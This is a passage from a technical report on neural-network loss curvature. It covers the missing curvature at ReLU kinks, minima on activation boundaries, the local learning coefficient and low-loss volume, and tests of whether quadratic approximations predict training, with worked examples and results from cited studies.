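Suppose a change in the weights raises a unit's input by a small amount δ on every example. Where the unit was already on, its output rises by exactly δ, as the linear approximation predicts. Where its input was between −δ and 0, the unit switches on, and the linear approximation misses an output that averages δ/2. If p is the density of the unit's inputs at zero, this happens on a fraction pδ of the examples. The average error is therefore about

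pδ²/2.

Itin proves this result, with a correction of order δ³. The error grows with the square of the step, so on average the kinks act like ordinary curvature of strength p.

The kinks' effect on the loss also depends on whether the extra output reduces the error. In a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss, each kink's contribution is multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight and the example's residual, so the missing curvature can have either sign. It is entirely in the residual term, since the Gauss-Newton term uses only first derivatives. It is zero wherever the errors average to zero at every input, as they do at Arjevani's 18-weight minimum and at the perfect fit in Kühn and Rosenow's 460-weight network.

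With Gaussian inputs, the missing part has a formula. Let one unit, ReLU(w·x), learn to imitate another, ReLU(v·x), under the squared loss. Suppose w and v have length 1 and the angle between them is θ. The regular Hessian gives a curvature of ½ in every direction. In the direction that turns w towards v, the population curvature is

½ − (sin θ)/π.

The curvature is ½ − (sin θ)/2π in directions perpendicular to both vectors and stays at ½ along w. If w and v are at right angles, the curvature is about 0.18 towards v and 0.34 in directions perpendicular to both, so automatic differentiation overstates the curvature towards v by a factor of 2.75. The correction is negative because, on the boundary, the learning unit outputs zero while its target is zero or positive. Switching the unit on reduces the error, which lowers the curvature of the average loss.

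With several units, the boundary terms enter the Hessian with opposite signs. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) gives the population Hessian for two units trained to match two target units, specialising a formula by Safran and Shamir. Each learning unit's own block is the regular part, again ½ times the identity, plus the boundary term for the other learning unit, minus the boundary terms for the two target units. The boundary terms cancel when the learning units match their targets. Itin derives the general version for units with normalised weights and calculates it for networks of one, three and four units that do not match their targets. In these networks, the eigenvalues of the boundary contribution range from −0.95 to 0.07.

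### The value that software assigns

Dauphin and colleagues point out that ReLU's second derivative is undefined at zero, and that practical implementations set it to 0 there. Choosing another finite value at z = 0 would not recover the missing average curvature of 0.399 in Arjevani's example, because the probability of drawing X = 0 is zero. The convention matters where exact zeros are common, for instance in a unit that has no bias when every unit feeding it is off.

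Some theoretical papers adopt the same rule as an explicit assumption. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) and *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) both write the second derivatives of a ReLU network using Dirac deltas, then assume that no kink in the network's output falls on a data point, which sets every delta to zero. They therefore define flatness by the regular Hessian.

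### Linear in the inputs, not in all the weights

The zero second derivative of ReLU has led to a common error. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) states that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its output with respect to the weights are zero almost everywhere. It concludes that the Hessian of the loss is just the Gauss-Newton term, and uses this to bound the Hessian's eigenvalues. *Model Merging* (2026) repeats the argument.

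A ReLU network is indeed piecewise linear in its inputs. But its layers multiply one another's weights, so it is not piecewise linear in all of them jointly. The smallest counterexample is

f = a·ReLU(bx).

Where the unit is active, f = abx and ∂²f/∂a∂b = x. The matrix of second derivatives has zeros on its diagonal and x off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are x and −x. With x = 1 and b positive, this is the two-weight network from the start of the report. Dropping the second derivatives of its output from the loss Hessian would remove the negative curvature at a = b = ½.

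The claim is correct if only one layer's weights vary, because the output is piecewise linear in each layer's weights separately. The conclusion about the Hessian also holds when the network fits every target exactly, since the residuals are then zero. Otherwise, the bounds in these two papers cover only part of the regular Hessian.

Within a region where the same units stay active, the network's output is multilinear in the weights. It is a sum of products that each contain at most one weight from each layer. No weight is multiplied by itself, so every diagonal entry of the regular residual term is zero. This holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without normalisation layers or weights shared between layers.

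For such networks, the eigenvalues of the regular residual term add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, some are positive and some are negative. The trace of the regular Hessian therefore equals that of the Gauss-Newton term and contains no information about the residual term. The zero sum may help explain why Papyan found an almost symmetric residual spectrum for VGG11 on training data, although it does not by itself require symmetry.

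### Minima on activation boundaries

The boundaries fill no volume in weight space, so a randomly chosen point almost never lies on one. But Laurent and von Brecht (2018) prove in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* that with the hinge loss, all local minima lie on boundaries, except those in regions where the loss is completely flat.

Their theorem concerns the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), where the label y is 1 or −1 and f is the network's output. The loss is zero once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Because the hinge loss is a ReLU function, the loss, like the network, is multilinear between boundaries, apart from a constant. The diagonal of its Hessian is zero there, and so is the trace. A function whose Hessian has zero trace throughout an open region is harmonic, and a harmonic function cannot have a local minimum inside a connected region unless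 it is constant. Every local minimum must therefore lie on a boundary or in a region of constant loss.

Let a model with one weight w have output wx, with one training example at x = 1 labelled 1 and another at x = 2 labelled −1. No value of w classifies both correctly. The average hinge loss has its minimum of 0.75 at w = −½, where its slope jumps from −½ to ½. The second derivative is zero on either side of this point, although the minimum is a sharp corner.

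Laurent and von Brecht also show that minima that do not touch a flat region have positive loss. For fully connected networks of leaky ReLU units and almost all datasets, minima in or beside a flat region have zero loss. The Hessian cannot be used to compare hinge-loss minima, because it is zero in the flat regions and does not exist at the corners. Away from boundaries, it has both positive and negative eigenvalues unless it is zero.

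The proof does not carry over to the squared and cross-entropy losses, which add the positive trace of the Gauss-Newton term. Under these losses a minimum can lie inside a region, as the perfect fit a = b = 1 does in the two-weight example. But it can also lie exactly on a boundary. Suppose the only trainable number is the bias b in ReLU(x + b), and there are two examples, with a target of −3 at x = 0 and a target of 3 at x = 2. The average squared loss is

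L(b) = ¼(ReLU(b) + 3)² + ¼(ReLU(2 + b) − 3)².

At b = 0 the slope is −½ on the left and 1 on the right, so this is a strict minimum with a corner. With the usual conventions, software reports a slope of −½ and a curvature of ½ there. The curvature alone predicts that a step of 0.1 will raise the loss by 0.0025. The loss actually rises by 0.0525 for a step to the left and 0.105 for a step to the right.

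Small changes in the data don't move this minimum away from the corner. It stays at exactly b = 0 if either target or both change by up to 0.5. The jump in slope at a boundary is proportional to the residual on the example concerned, so a network that fits every target exactly has no such corners under the squared loss. With cross-entropy, the residuals never quite reach zero, but the jumps shrink as the fit improves.

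A simple condition rules out a boundary minimum. If no unit's input is zero on any training example, there is some distance within which no unit can switch, and the regular Hessian is exact within it. For a network with one hidden layer, this distance is at least the smallest value of

|wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ| / √(|xᵢ|² + 1)

over all hidden units j and examples i. This activation margin can be tiny. With 20 hidden units and 1,000 examples there are 20,000 inputs to check. If their density at zero is 0.4, the one closest to zero typically has a magnitude of about 0.00006, and dividing by the length of the data vector makes the margin smaller still. The eigenvalue test for a minimum is then valid, but only over a distance far shorter than a normal training step.

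Some theories of generalisation need more than a margin at one point. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) use the inverse of the Hessian to calculate how a minimum responds to a change in the labels. They assume that the network is twice continuously differentiable near the minimum for almost every set of labels, and note that ReLU networks need additional conditions. In the bias example, the minimum does not move when the targets change slightly, but a calculation using the inverse of a curvature of ½ or 1 gives a nonzero shift.

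There is less evidence about where ordinary training ends. Yun and colleagues cover the squared and cross-entropy losses, but their experiments mainly show that their test is computationally practical. In Itin's experiments on image classifiers, late training did not stay within one region. In small ReLU networks trained with a constant learning rate, between 1.3% and 6.3% of the units' inputs changed sign in a single step. This shows that training steps are much longer than the activation margin, but not that the minima lie on boundaries.

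### Gradient penalties need a second derivative

A training method that uses Hessian-vector products can behave differently with ReLU than with a smooth activation, even when ordinary training does not. Dauphin and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a gradient penalty, which adds ρ times the length of the gradient g to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is ρHg/|g|, so each update contains a Hessian-vector product. For a ReLU network, the software computes this product with the regular Hessian. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

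Without a penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either activation function. As ρ increased to 0.1, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU. The same happened with a different network on CIFAR-10. All the comparisons used averages over five training runs.

GELU and ReLU differ in more than their second derivatives, so this result alone cannot identify the second derivative as the cause. Dauphin and colleagues therefore changed only the second derivative that the software used. Their "augmented ReLU" kept ReLU's output and first derivative but replaced its second derivative with a narrow bell curve around zero. Their "diminished GELU" kept GELU's output and first derivative but set its second derivative to zero. When trained on ImageNet with the penalty, the augmented ReLU nearly matched ordinary GELU, while the diminished GELU did about as badly as ordinary ReLU.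 This is strong evidence that ReLU did badly with the penalty because its second derivative was missing.

Making an activation function almost as sharp as ReLU did not solve the problem. The team tried β-GELU, whose bend narrows to a width of about 1/β, so it approaches ReLU as β increases. Accuracy fell as β increased when they used a fixed penalty, but β made no difference without the penalty. They attribute the fall to noise, because only the few examples near a kink contribute, and each contributes a large amount. If β-GELU replaces ReLU in Arjevani's example, the average second derivative stays close to 0.4. But the standard deviation of a 1,000-sample average rises from about 0.05 at β = 10 to 0.56 at β = 1,000, which is larger than the curvature itself.

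Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) worked with both activation functions. It takes a small step uphill, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation this is a gradient penalty, but the step has a finite length and can cross boundaries, like the finite difference of width 0.1 above. The experiments therefore show that curvature from the kinks can help an optimiser. They do not measure how much this curvature would change a ReLU network's spectrum.

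### ReLU against Softplus

Itin measured the missing curvature along actual training steps by comparing the real change in loss with the change predicted from the gradient and regular Hessian, for the whole step and for ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 of it. For a smooth network, the error should shrink with the cube of the step length, so its ratio to the quadratic term should halve whenever the step halves. If kinks cause the error, it should shrink only with the square, so the ratio should stay the same.

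The smooth activation function in these experiments was Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, with a bend of width 0.5 or 0.05. Both networks were ResNet-18s, the thin one with 43,692 weights and the wider one with 176,178. They were trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The table gives the error as a percentage of the quadratic term. Each rate in the first column is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay.

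| Network | Activation | Error at 1/16 of a step | Error at a full step | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, rate 0.0001 | ReLU | −9.3% | −10.5% | 70.6% |
| | Softplus 0.5 | −0.3% | −4.8% | 73.1% |
| | Softplus 0.05 | 0.1% | −2.3% | 70.3% |
| Thin, rate 0.001 | ReLU | −12.0% | −23.7% | 69.9% |
| | Softplus 0.5 | −1.0% | −14.1% | 73.2% |
| | Softplus 0.05 | −1.1% | −13.0% | 71.0% |
| Wider, rate 0.0001 | ReLU | −60.0% | −73.2% | 80.1% |
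| | Softplus 0.5 | −0.8% | −10.9% | 75.2% |

With Softplus the error almost disappears for short steps, but with ReLU much of it remains, as the pδ²/2 calculation predicts. This also holds for the narrower Softplus, even where a typical step changed the units' inputs by nearly four times the width of the bend. In the thin ReLU network, the regular Hessian overestimated the curvature along the step by about 7% to 12% across the three rates tested. The boundaries therefore contributed negative curvature, as they do for a single unit that imitates another.

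For the wider ReLU network, an error of −73% means that the regular Hessian predicts almost four times the real curvature over a full step. This figure needs more caution because it comes from one run, whose other curvature measurements contradict each other. The curvature along the average gradient came out about eleven times as large as the sharpness, which is impossible for a single matrix. Itin suggests that the Lanczos estimate may have missed the top of the spectrum or that the gradient estimate was too small, and excludes the run from statements about eigenvalues.

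ReLU also gave a higher sharpness in the thin networks. At the larger learning rate, the largest eigenvalue of the regular Hessian reached 91% of the stability limit (2 divided by the learning rate) with ReLU, 70% with Softplus of width 0.5, and 50% with the narrower Softplus. Smoothness did not consistently improve accuracy. In the thin network, Softplus of width 0.5 was 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than ReLU, while the narrower Softplus was about the same as ReLU. In the wider network, ReLU was ahead by almost five points. Each setting had only two runs in the thin network and one in the wider network.

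Further runs used momentum, which averages gradients over past steps. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU error again grew roughly with the square of the step length, and the Softplus error nearly with the cube. On CIFAR-100, the ReLU error at the smaller rate was positive in one run and negative in another, and elsewhere it was too small to distinguish from noise. The CIFAR-100 networks had also learned little, with test accuracies of 19% to 29%. A negative boundary contribution is therefore not a general property of ReLU classifiers.

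A smaller test checks the theory more precisely. For ReLU units that imitate other units on Gaussian inputs, Itin's formula predicts a boundary contribution of −2.131% of the regular curvature along SGD steps. The measured value was −2.127%, with a standard error of 0.018 percentage points.

### Reporting curvature for a ReLU network

The Gauss-Newton spectrum is the easiest to interpret because it doesn't require the second derivative of ReLU. Averaging over the data misses no contribution from the boundaries where units switch on or off, and most of what is known about outliers concerns this spectrum. However, it cannot show negative curvature, and on a finite dataset it can still change abruptly when a unit switches.

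Software that differentiates twice gives the regular Hessian, and the spectra that Sagun and colleagues and Papyan obtained for ReLU networks are spectra of this Hessian. A paper should say that it uses the regular Hessian and, if exact zeros are common, state the value used at z = 0. What the regular Hessian omits matters less for the large outliers in these spectra than for the bulk, because the outliers come mainly from the Gauss-Newton term, while the bulk in Papyan's training-data spectra came mostly from the residual term.

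Finite-step measurements can include the curvature that comes from ReLU units switching on or off. Reports of these measurements should give the length and direction of the step, the number of examples and, ideally, the share of units' inputs that changed sign. Repeating the measurement at several lengths helps, because a value that stays constant while many units switch is a reasonable estimate of average curvature. At much shorter lengths, the measurement reflects only the regular Hessian. The same applies to the gradient differences that Granziol and Juarev used for Hessian-vector products, if the network has ReLU units.

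The other option is to smooth the activation function and report the width of the region that was smoothed. Training with the smooth function gives an ordinary Hessian, but for a different network. Smoothing after training keeps the same weights but changes the outputs, so the loss and its gradient need to be rechecked before treating the point as a minimum.

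## Whether the loss stays flat away from the minimum

A Hessian eigenvalue λ measures the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector at a single point. At a minimum, a step of length s along that eigenvector raises the loss by approximately λs²/2, but the eigenvalue doesn't determine how large s can be before the approximation fails. If λ is zero, any change in the loss comes from higher-order terms. ReLU's kinks are one source of error, but smooth losses also depart from the quadratic approximation.

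### Two losses with the same Hessian

The functions x² + y⁴ and x² + x²y² both have a minimum of zero at the origin, and their Hessians there are identical, with eigenvalue 2 along the x axis and 0 along the y axis. Along the y axis, x² + y⁴ rises to 0.0001 at y = 0.1, 1 at y = 1 and 16 at y = 2. The other function equals x²(1 + y²), so it is zero everywhere on the y axis.

The loss x² + x²y² is zero everywhere on the line x = 0, but the minima on that line get much sharper as y moves away from zero. The curvature in the x direction is 2(1 + y²), which grows from 2 at the origin to 20 at y = 3.

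Arjevani calls a direction flat if it is tangent to the set of weights with the same loss. At a local minimum, every flat direction is null, but a null direction need not be flat. For example, the y direction is null at the minimum of x² + y⁴, but the function increases along it. Away from minima, a flat direction need not be null. The function x² − y² is constant along the lines x = y and x = −y, but its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so it has no null directions.

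In Arjevani's regression network with d inputs, the null directions really are flat. The perfect minima form a surface with d(d + 2) dimensions, which equals the number of zero eigenvalues, so every null direction is tangent to that surface.

### The volume of the low-loss region

One way to compare minima is to measure how much of weight space has a loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. For the bowl x² + y², this region is a disc of area πε. For x² + y⁴, substitute x = ε^(1/2)u and y = ε^(1/4)v. The condition x² + y⁴ ≤ ε becomes u² + v⁴ ≤ 1, which no longer contains ε, and the area is

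ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) · 4∫₀¹√(1 − v⁴) dv ≈ 3.50 ε^(3/4).

Dividing the tolerance ε by 16 divides the area of the bowl's low-loss region by 16, but it divides the area for x² + y⁴ by only 8. The low-loss region of x² + x²y² has infinite area, so the table gives the area of only the part with |y| ≤ 1, which is about 3.53 ε^(1/2).

| Loss | Eigenvalues at the origin | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Exponent of ε |
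|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | 0.11 | 0.0035 | 3/4 |
| x² + x²y², with \|y\| ≤ 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 1/2 |

In the usual formula, the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its minimum value is proportional to ε^(p/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, where p is the number of weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that this formula fails when an eigenvalue is zero, because the determinant is then zero too. The exponent p/2 is also wrong in that case.

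Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models with such minima, uses a more general formula:

V(ε) ≈ C ε^κ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) use that name for the exponent κ. A smaller κ means the low-loss volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance ε falls. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving ε divides the volume by 2^κ, so specifying the weights takes κ more bits each time the tolerance halves.

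The whole number m is 1 in all three examples in the table, but it can be larger where valleys cross. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) mentions this possibility alongside quartic growth. For instance, the function x²y² is zero on both axes and has κ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm reflects the extra low-loss volume near the crossing.

### What the coefficient adds to a count of zeros

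The number of zero eigenvalues bounds κ but does not determine it. Suppose a smooth loss has a minimum with r positive eigenvalues and p − r zeros. Each positive eigenvalue contributes ½. In the remaining directions the loss has no quadratic term, and it cannot have a cubic term because that would take it below the minimum on one side. The volume therefore shrinks fastest when the loss grows quartically, which contributes ¼ per direction, and slowest when the loss is exactly flat, which contributes nothing. So κ lies between r/2 and (p + r)/4. For two weights and one zero eigenvalue, the range is ½ to ¾, and the two example losses attain these limits.

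When the minima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, κ is half the number of directions that leave the surface. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives examples from a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. κ is 7 at a critical point where five features form a pentagon, and 8.5 at one where all six form a hexagon, because the hexagon fixes three more parameters. In such cases, counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues is enough to find κ. The count fails when both eigenvalues of a two-weight loss are zero. This happens at the origin for both x²y² and Lau and colleagues' example w₁²w₂⁴, but κ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second.

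The coefficient also avoids an error that can arise when the loss is tested along straight lines. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)²/2, a straight step of length s along the null direction at a = b = 1 raises the loss by s⁴/8, which suggests a quartic minimum and κ = ¾. But the zero-loss solutions form a curve, and the region with loss below ε is a strip around it whose width is proportional to √ε, so κ is ½. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the coefficient unchanged, so it does not matter that the strip is curved.

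Like the rank, however, κ does not depend on the size of the positive eigenvalues. The 460-weight network of Kühn and Rosenow has 440 positive eigenvalues, and its 20 zero eigenvalues come from exact rescaling, so κ is 220. The 377 tiny eigenvalues contribute 188.5 of that total, although many of their directions would look flat at any practical tolerance. Adding 0.0005y² to x² + y⁴ has a similar effect. The second eigenvalue becomes 0.001 and κ rises from ¾ to 1, but the new term exceeds y⁴ only for |y| below about 0.022. At tolerances much above a millionth, the area still shrinks roughly as ε^(3/4).

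In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient at a finite scale. Lau and colleagues draw random weights w near the trained weights w*, with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where n is the number of examples, β = 1/log n, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is nβ times the average excess loss of the samples. For a purely quadratic direction with eigenvalue λ, this works out as

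½ · λ / (λ + γ/(nβ)).

With 50,000 examples and γ = 100, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.49 and an eigenvalue of 0.001 contributes 0.02. Each very small eigenvalue therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate, and the choice of γ partly determines which eigenvalues count as very small.

Exact coefficients are known for few networks. Among these are deep linear networks, where Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the theoretical values for up to 100 million weights. The true values for ResNet18, an image classifier, are unknown, so they compare their estimates for it only with one another. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that some sampling algorithms recover the known coefficients better than others. They also point out that the usual convergence guarantees do not cover deep linear networks, because the loss grows too fast far from the minimum.

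### Growth faster and slower than quadratic

The squared loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. For the two-weight network, N is 2, and a step of length s from a = b = 1 along the steep direction (1, 1) gives a loss of

s² + s³/√2 + s⁴/8.

The quadratic prediction is s², which is 1 at both s = 1 and s = −1. The actual loss is 1.83 at s = 1 and 0.42 at s = −1, so along this direction it grows faster than predicted on one side of the minimum and slower on the other.

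Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, compared the true loss with the quadratic prediction along individual eigenvectors. They used a ReLU network with 3.3 million weights that classified MNIST digits, and moved the weights along each eigenvector by α times the gradient's component in that direction. Along the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue, the prediction was acceptable at α = 1, though it overestimated the change in loss. Along the one with the most negative eigenvalue, the prediction failed once α exceeded about 0.05 in either direction.

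They then fitted a parabola to the true loss along each eigenvector, for α up to 0.1 and up to 1. The fitted curvature was higher than the eigenvalue throughout, which seems inconsistent with the overestimate in the plotted example. The gap was much larger for negative eigenvalues, as one would expect, because the loss cannot fall below zero and any downward curve must eventually level off or turn up. The best step along an eigenvector was close to 1/λ for positive eigenvalues but seemed unrelated to λ for negative ones.

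Alain and colleagues took these measurements during training, not at a minimum, and the plotted example is from step 50. They computed only the eigenvalues largest in magnitude, which leaves out more than 99.99% of the spectrum. The measurements support the quadratic approximation in steep directions and undermine it in directions of negative curvature, but they don't test it in the bulk.

In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022), Ma, Kunin and colleagues ran gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient direction. For VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 on part of CIFAR-100, the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic. When they plotted VGG11's loss over a wider range, along both the gradient and a random direction, the minimum lay in a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. A large eigenvalue therefore does not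 rule out a wide region of fairly low loss.

Loss growth slower than quadratic can keep gradient descent from diverging. The function log cosh x has a curvature of 1 at its minimum and flattens out on both sides. With a learning rate of 4, gradient descent on a quadratic of curvature 1 multiplies the distance from the minimum by −3 at each step and diverges. On log cosh x it ends up alternating between about 1.9 and −1.9. Ma and colleagues prove this behaviour for a general class of one-dimensional functions and use it to explain the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers near the largest value at which gradient descent is stable for the given step size. The plots that show slower growth all measure the loss along the gradient, which in this regime probably lies largely in steep directions, so they are not evidence about the null directions either.

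### Random steps in language models

A random step tests how flat the loss is in an average direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to every weight in models with 7 to 8 billion weights and measured their benchmark scores. The scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves the score on one safety benchmark unchanged in over 90% of directions. Noise of this size moves the weights a total distance of about 870.

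In the worst direction found by search, the scores collapsed at the smallest distance plotted. This contrast with the effect of noise is unsurprising given the spectrum. Noise of 0.01 per weight moves the model by only about 0.01 along any one eigenvector. Under the quadratic approximation, that movement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1,000 would add 0.05 to the loss on average, while a step of length 0.1 along the same eigenvector would add 5.

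A benchmark score can stay constant while the loss changes, because each answer counts only as right or wrong. Chen and colleagues note that the basins appear mainly with benchmarks that require generated answers. With benchmarks based on the model's probabilities, the curves are smooth. Their results show that large random steps can leave a model's abilities intact, but not that the loss stays constant.

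Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around the trained weights where the network's output probabilities stay close to the original ones. They measured how far the weights could move in random directions before the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities exceeded a cut-off. The Hessian of this divergence at the trained weights is the Gauss-Newton term for cross-entropy. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated volume grew with the cut-off about as fast as it would for a quadratic bowl with no flat directions.

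This appears to contradict the lower learning coefficients that other researchers report. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their use of KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian weighting that stops flat directions from adding unlimited volume. The sampling may also contribute, because almost every random direction in a high-dimensional space has some component along the steep eigenvectors. For small cut-offs ε, the distance to the cut-off along a random direction therefore shrinks as √ε, even if many other directions are flat.

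The same problem makes the volumes hard to estimate. Suppose half the axes of an ellipsoid have radius 1 and the other half radius 100. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but in a typical random direction its surface is only about 1.4 from the center. Scherlis and Belrose tried to correct for this by sampling more often in directions where the Hessian had low curvature. In a network with 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian hardly improved the estimate, but using only its diagonal improved it considerably. They suggest that the region may not extend furthest in exactly the directions where curvature at the trained weights is lowest, though they cannot explain why the diagonal does better.

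### Paths between solutions

In 2016, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun reported an early test of whether separate solutions lie in the same low-loss region. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one with gradient descent and the other with SGD. At each stage of training, they computed the loss along the straight line between the two. The loss was completely flat along this line, even as the copies moved further apart. When the two networks started from different random weights, the loss along the line still fell during training but was less flat.

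Two minima can be joined by a path of constant loss even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. In the two-weight network, (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both perfect solutions. The loss is 0.16 at their midpoint but zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1 that joins them. No zero-loss path joins the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because any path between them must pass through a point where a or b is zero, and the loss there is ½.

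A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output is then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the path starts with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. First, a₁b₁ falls to zero while a₂b₂ rises to 1. Once a₁ and b₁ are both zero, they can fall together to −1 while a₂ and b₂ return to zero. The sum stays at 1 along the whole path, so the loss stays at zero. The spare unit that adds null directions to the Hessian therefore also connects two solutions that were separate without it. But the path bends, so the Hessian at either end is not enough to determine where it leads.

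### How far the quadratic model predicts training

Meterez and colleagues tested whether the quadratic model holds over the distances that weights move during training. They saved their 150-million-weight transformer after every 10% of its 3-billion-token training budget. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 10% of the budget on a quadratic approximation of the loss, with the original run's optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, and then evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss. The table shows what share of the total budget passed before the predicted fall in loss was off by more than 10%. The largest possible value is 10%, the length of each continued run.

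| Batch size (sequences) | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

The quadratic model fails within about 9 million tokens early in training but remains accurate for at least 250 million tokens near the end. The learning rate falls during training, so later steps are shorter and stay closer to the checkpoint. But runs with a constant learning rate and averaged weights gave similar results, so shorter steps probably don't explain the whole difference.

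Meterez and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton term for the curvature in this model, instead of the full Hessian, because negative eigenvalues would let the approximate loss fall without limit. The experiment shows that training can be predicted for a while without the residual term, but it does not test predictions from the full Hessian or along its negative eigenvectors.

A second approximation linearises the network but keeps the exact cross-entropy loss, which helps to locate the quadratic model's errors. From the 70% checkpoint, the linearised network stayed accurate for 3.5% to 7.7% of the budget, compared with 1.0% to 4.8% for the quadratic model, so part of the quadratic model's error comes from treating cross-entropy as a parabola. From the 10% checkpoint, the linearised network did no better than the quadratic model, so at that stage the change in the network's derivatives is already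 enough to make the prediction inaccurate.

### How wide is a valley with a small eigenvalue?

Suppose a minimum has an eigenvalue of 0.001, and a rise in loss of 0.01 is acceptable. The quadratic approximation allows a step of about 4.5 along the eigenvector. Now suppose the curvature along this line may change by as much as 1 per unit of distance. The rise after a step of length s could then be as large as

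0.0005s² + s³/6,

and the longest step guaranteed to be safe is only 0.39. An eigenvalue of exactly zero would give the same figure to two decimal places. The guarantee depends almost entirely on how fast the curvature can change, which the spectrum at the minimum does not show.

The loss can be flat along each of two directions and still rise when the weights move along both at once. For example, x²y² is zero along both axes, but a step of length s from the origin along the diagonal between them raises it to s⁴/4. Testing null eigenvectors one at a time can therefore miss such a rise.

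Knowing why an eigenvalue is zero can establish that the loss stays flat far from the minimum. For example, if the zero comes from the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU unit, the loss is constant along the curve that rescaling traces out, for every positive scale factor. When the cause of a zero or near-zero eigenvalue is unknown, researchers have to move the weights and measure how far the loss stays flat.

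## Training experiments on large and tiny eigenvalues

Gradient descent uses the same learning rate along every eigenvector of the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, large eigenvalues limit that learning rate, which makes training slow along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Researchers have tested how far this holds for real networks by changing the learning rate, the batch size and the directions in which the weights may move.

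### One learning rate for every direction

Let a quadratic loss have Hessian H and its minimum at w*. The gradient at w is H(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent changes the error e = w − w* to

e − ηHe = (I − ηH)e.

Since Hv = λv for an eigenvector v, each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement from the minimum along v by 1 − ηλ, as described at the start of the report. The largest stable eigenvalue is therefore 2/η, or 200 at a learning rate of η = 0.01.

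| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Error along the eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | −1.5 | Changes sign at each step and grows 58-fold in 10 steps |
| 200 | −1 | Jumps back and forth without shrinking |
| 199 | −0.99 | Changes sign at each step and halves in 69 steps |
| 100 | 0 | Disappears in one step |
| 1 | 0.99 | Halves in 69 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.99999 | Halves in about 69,000 steps |
| −1 | 1.01 | Doubles in 70 steps |

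At any stable learning rate, halving the error along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue λ takes at least about 0.35λ₁/λ steps, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Speed therefore depends on the ratio between eigenvalues. Doubling all of them and halving the learning rate would leave the speed unchanged.

Slow directions matter only if they account for a significant part of the loss. An error of 1 along an eigenvector with λ = 0.001 adds 0.0005 to the loss, but the same error along each of a million such eigenvectors adds 500.

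In a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the distance from the stationary point grows at any learning rate, though more slowly at a lower one. On a real loss, this movement takes the weights downhill and out of the region around the stationary point. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao observed this in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum of a ResNet-32 image classifier at the start of training but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the total.

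### Outliers and batch normalisation

Ghorbani and colleagues asked in 2019 whether outlier eigenvalues slow training. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues very close to zero contributed almost half of the sum of absolute eigenvalues. If the error were equal in all directions, roughly half of the remaining loss would lie in those directions, where gradient descent is slowest.

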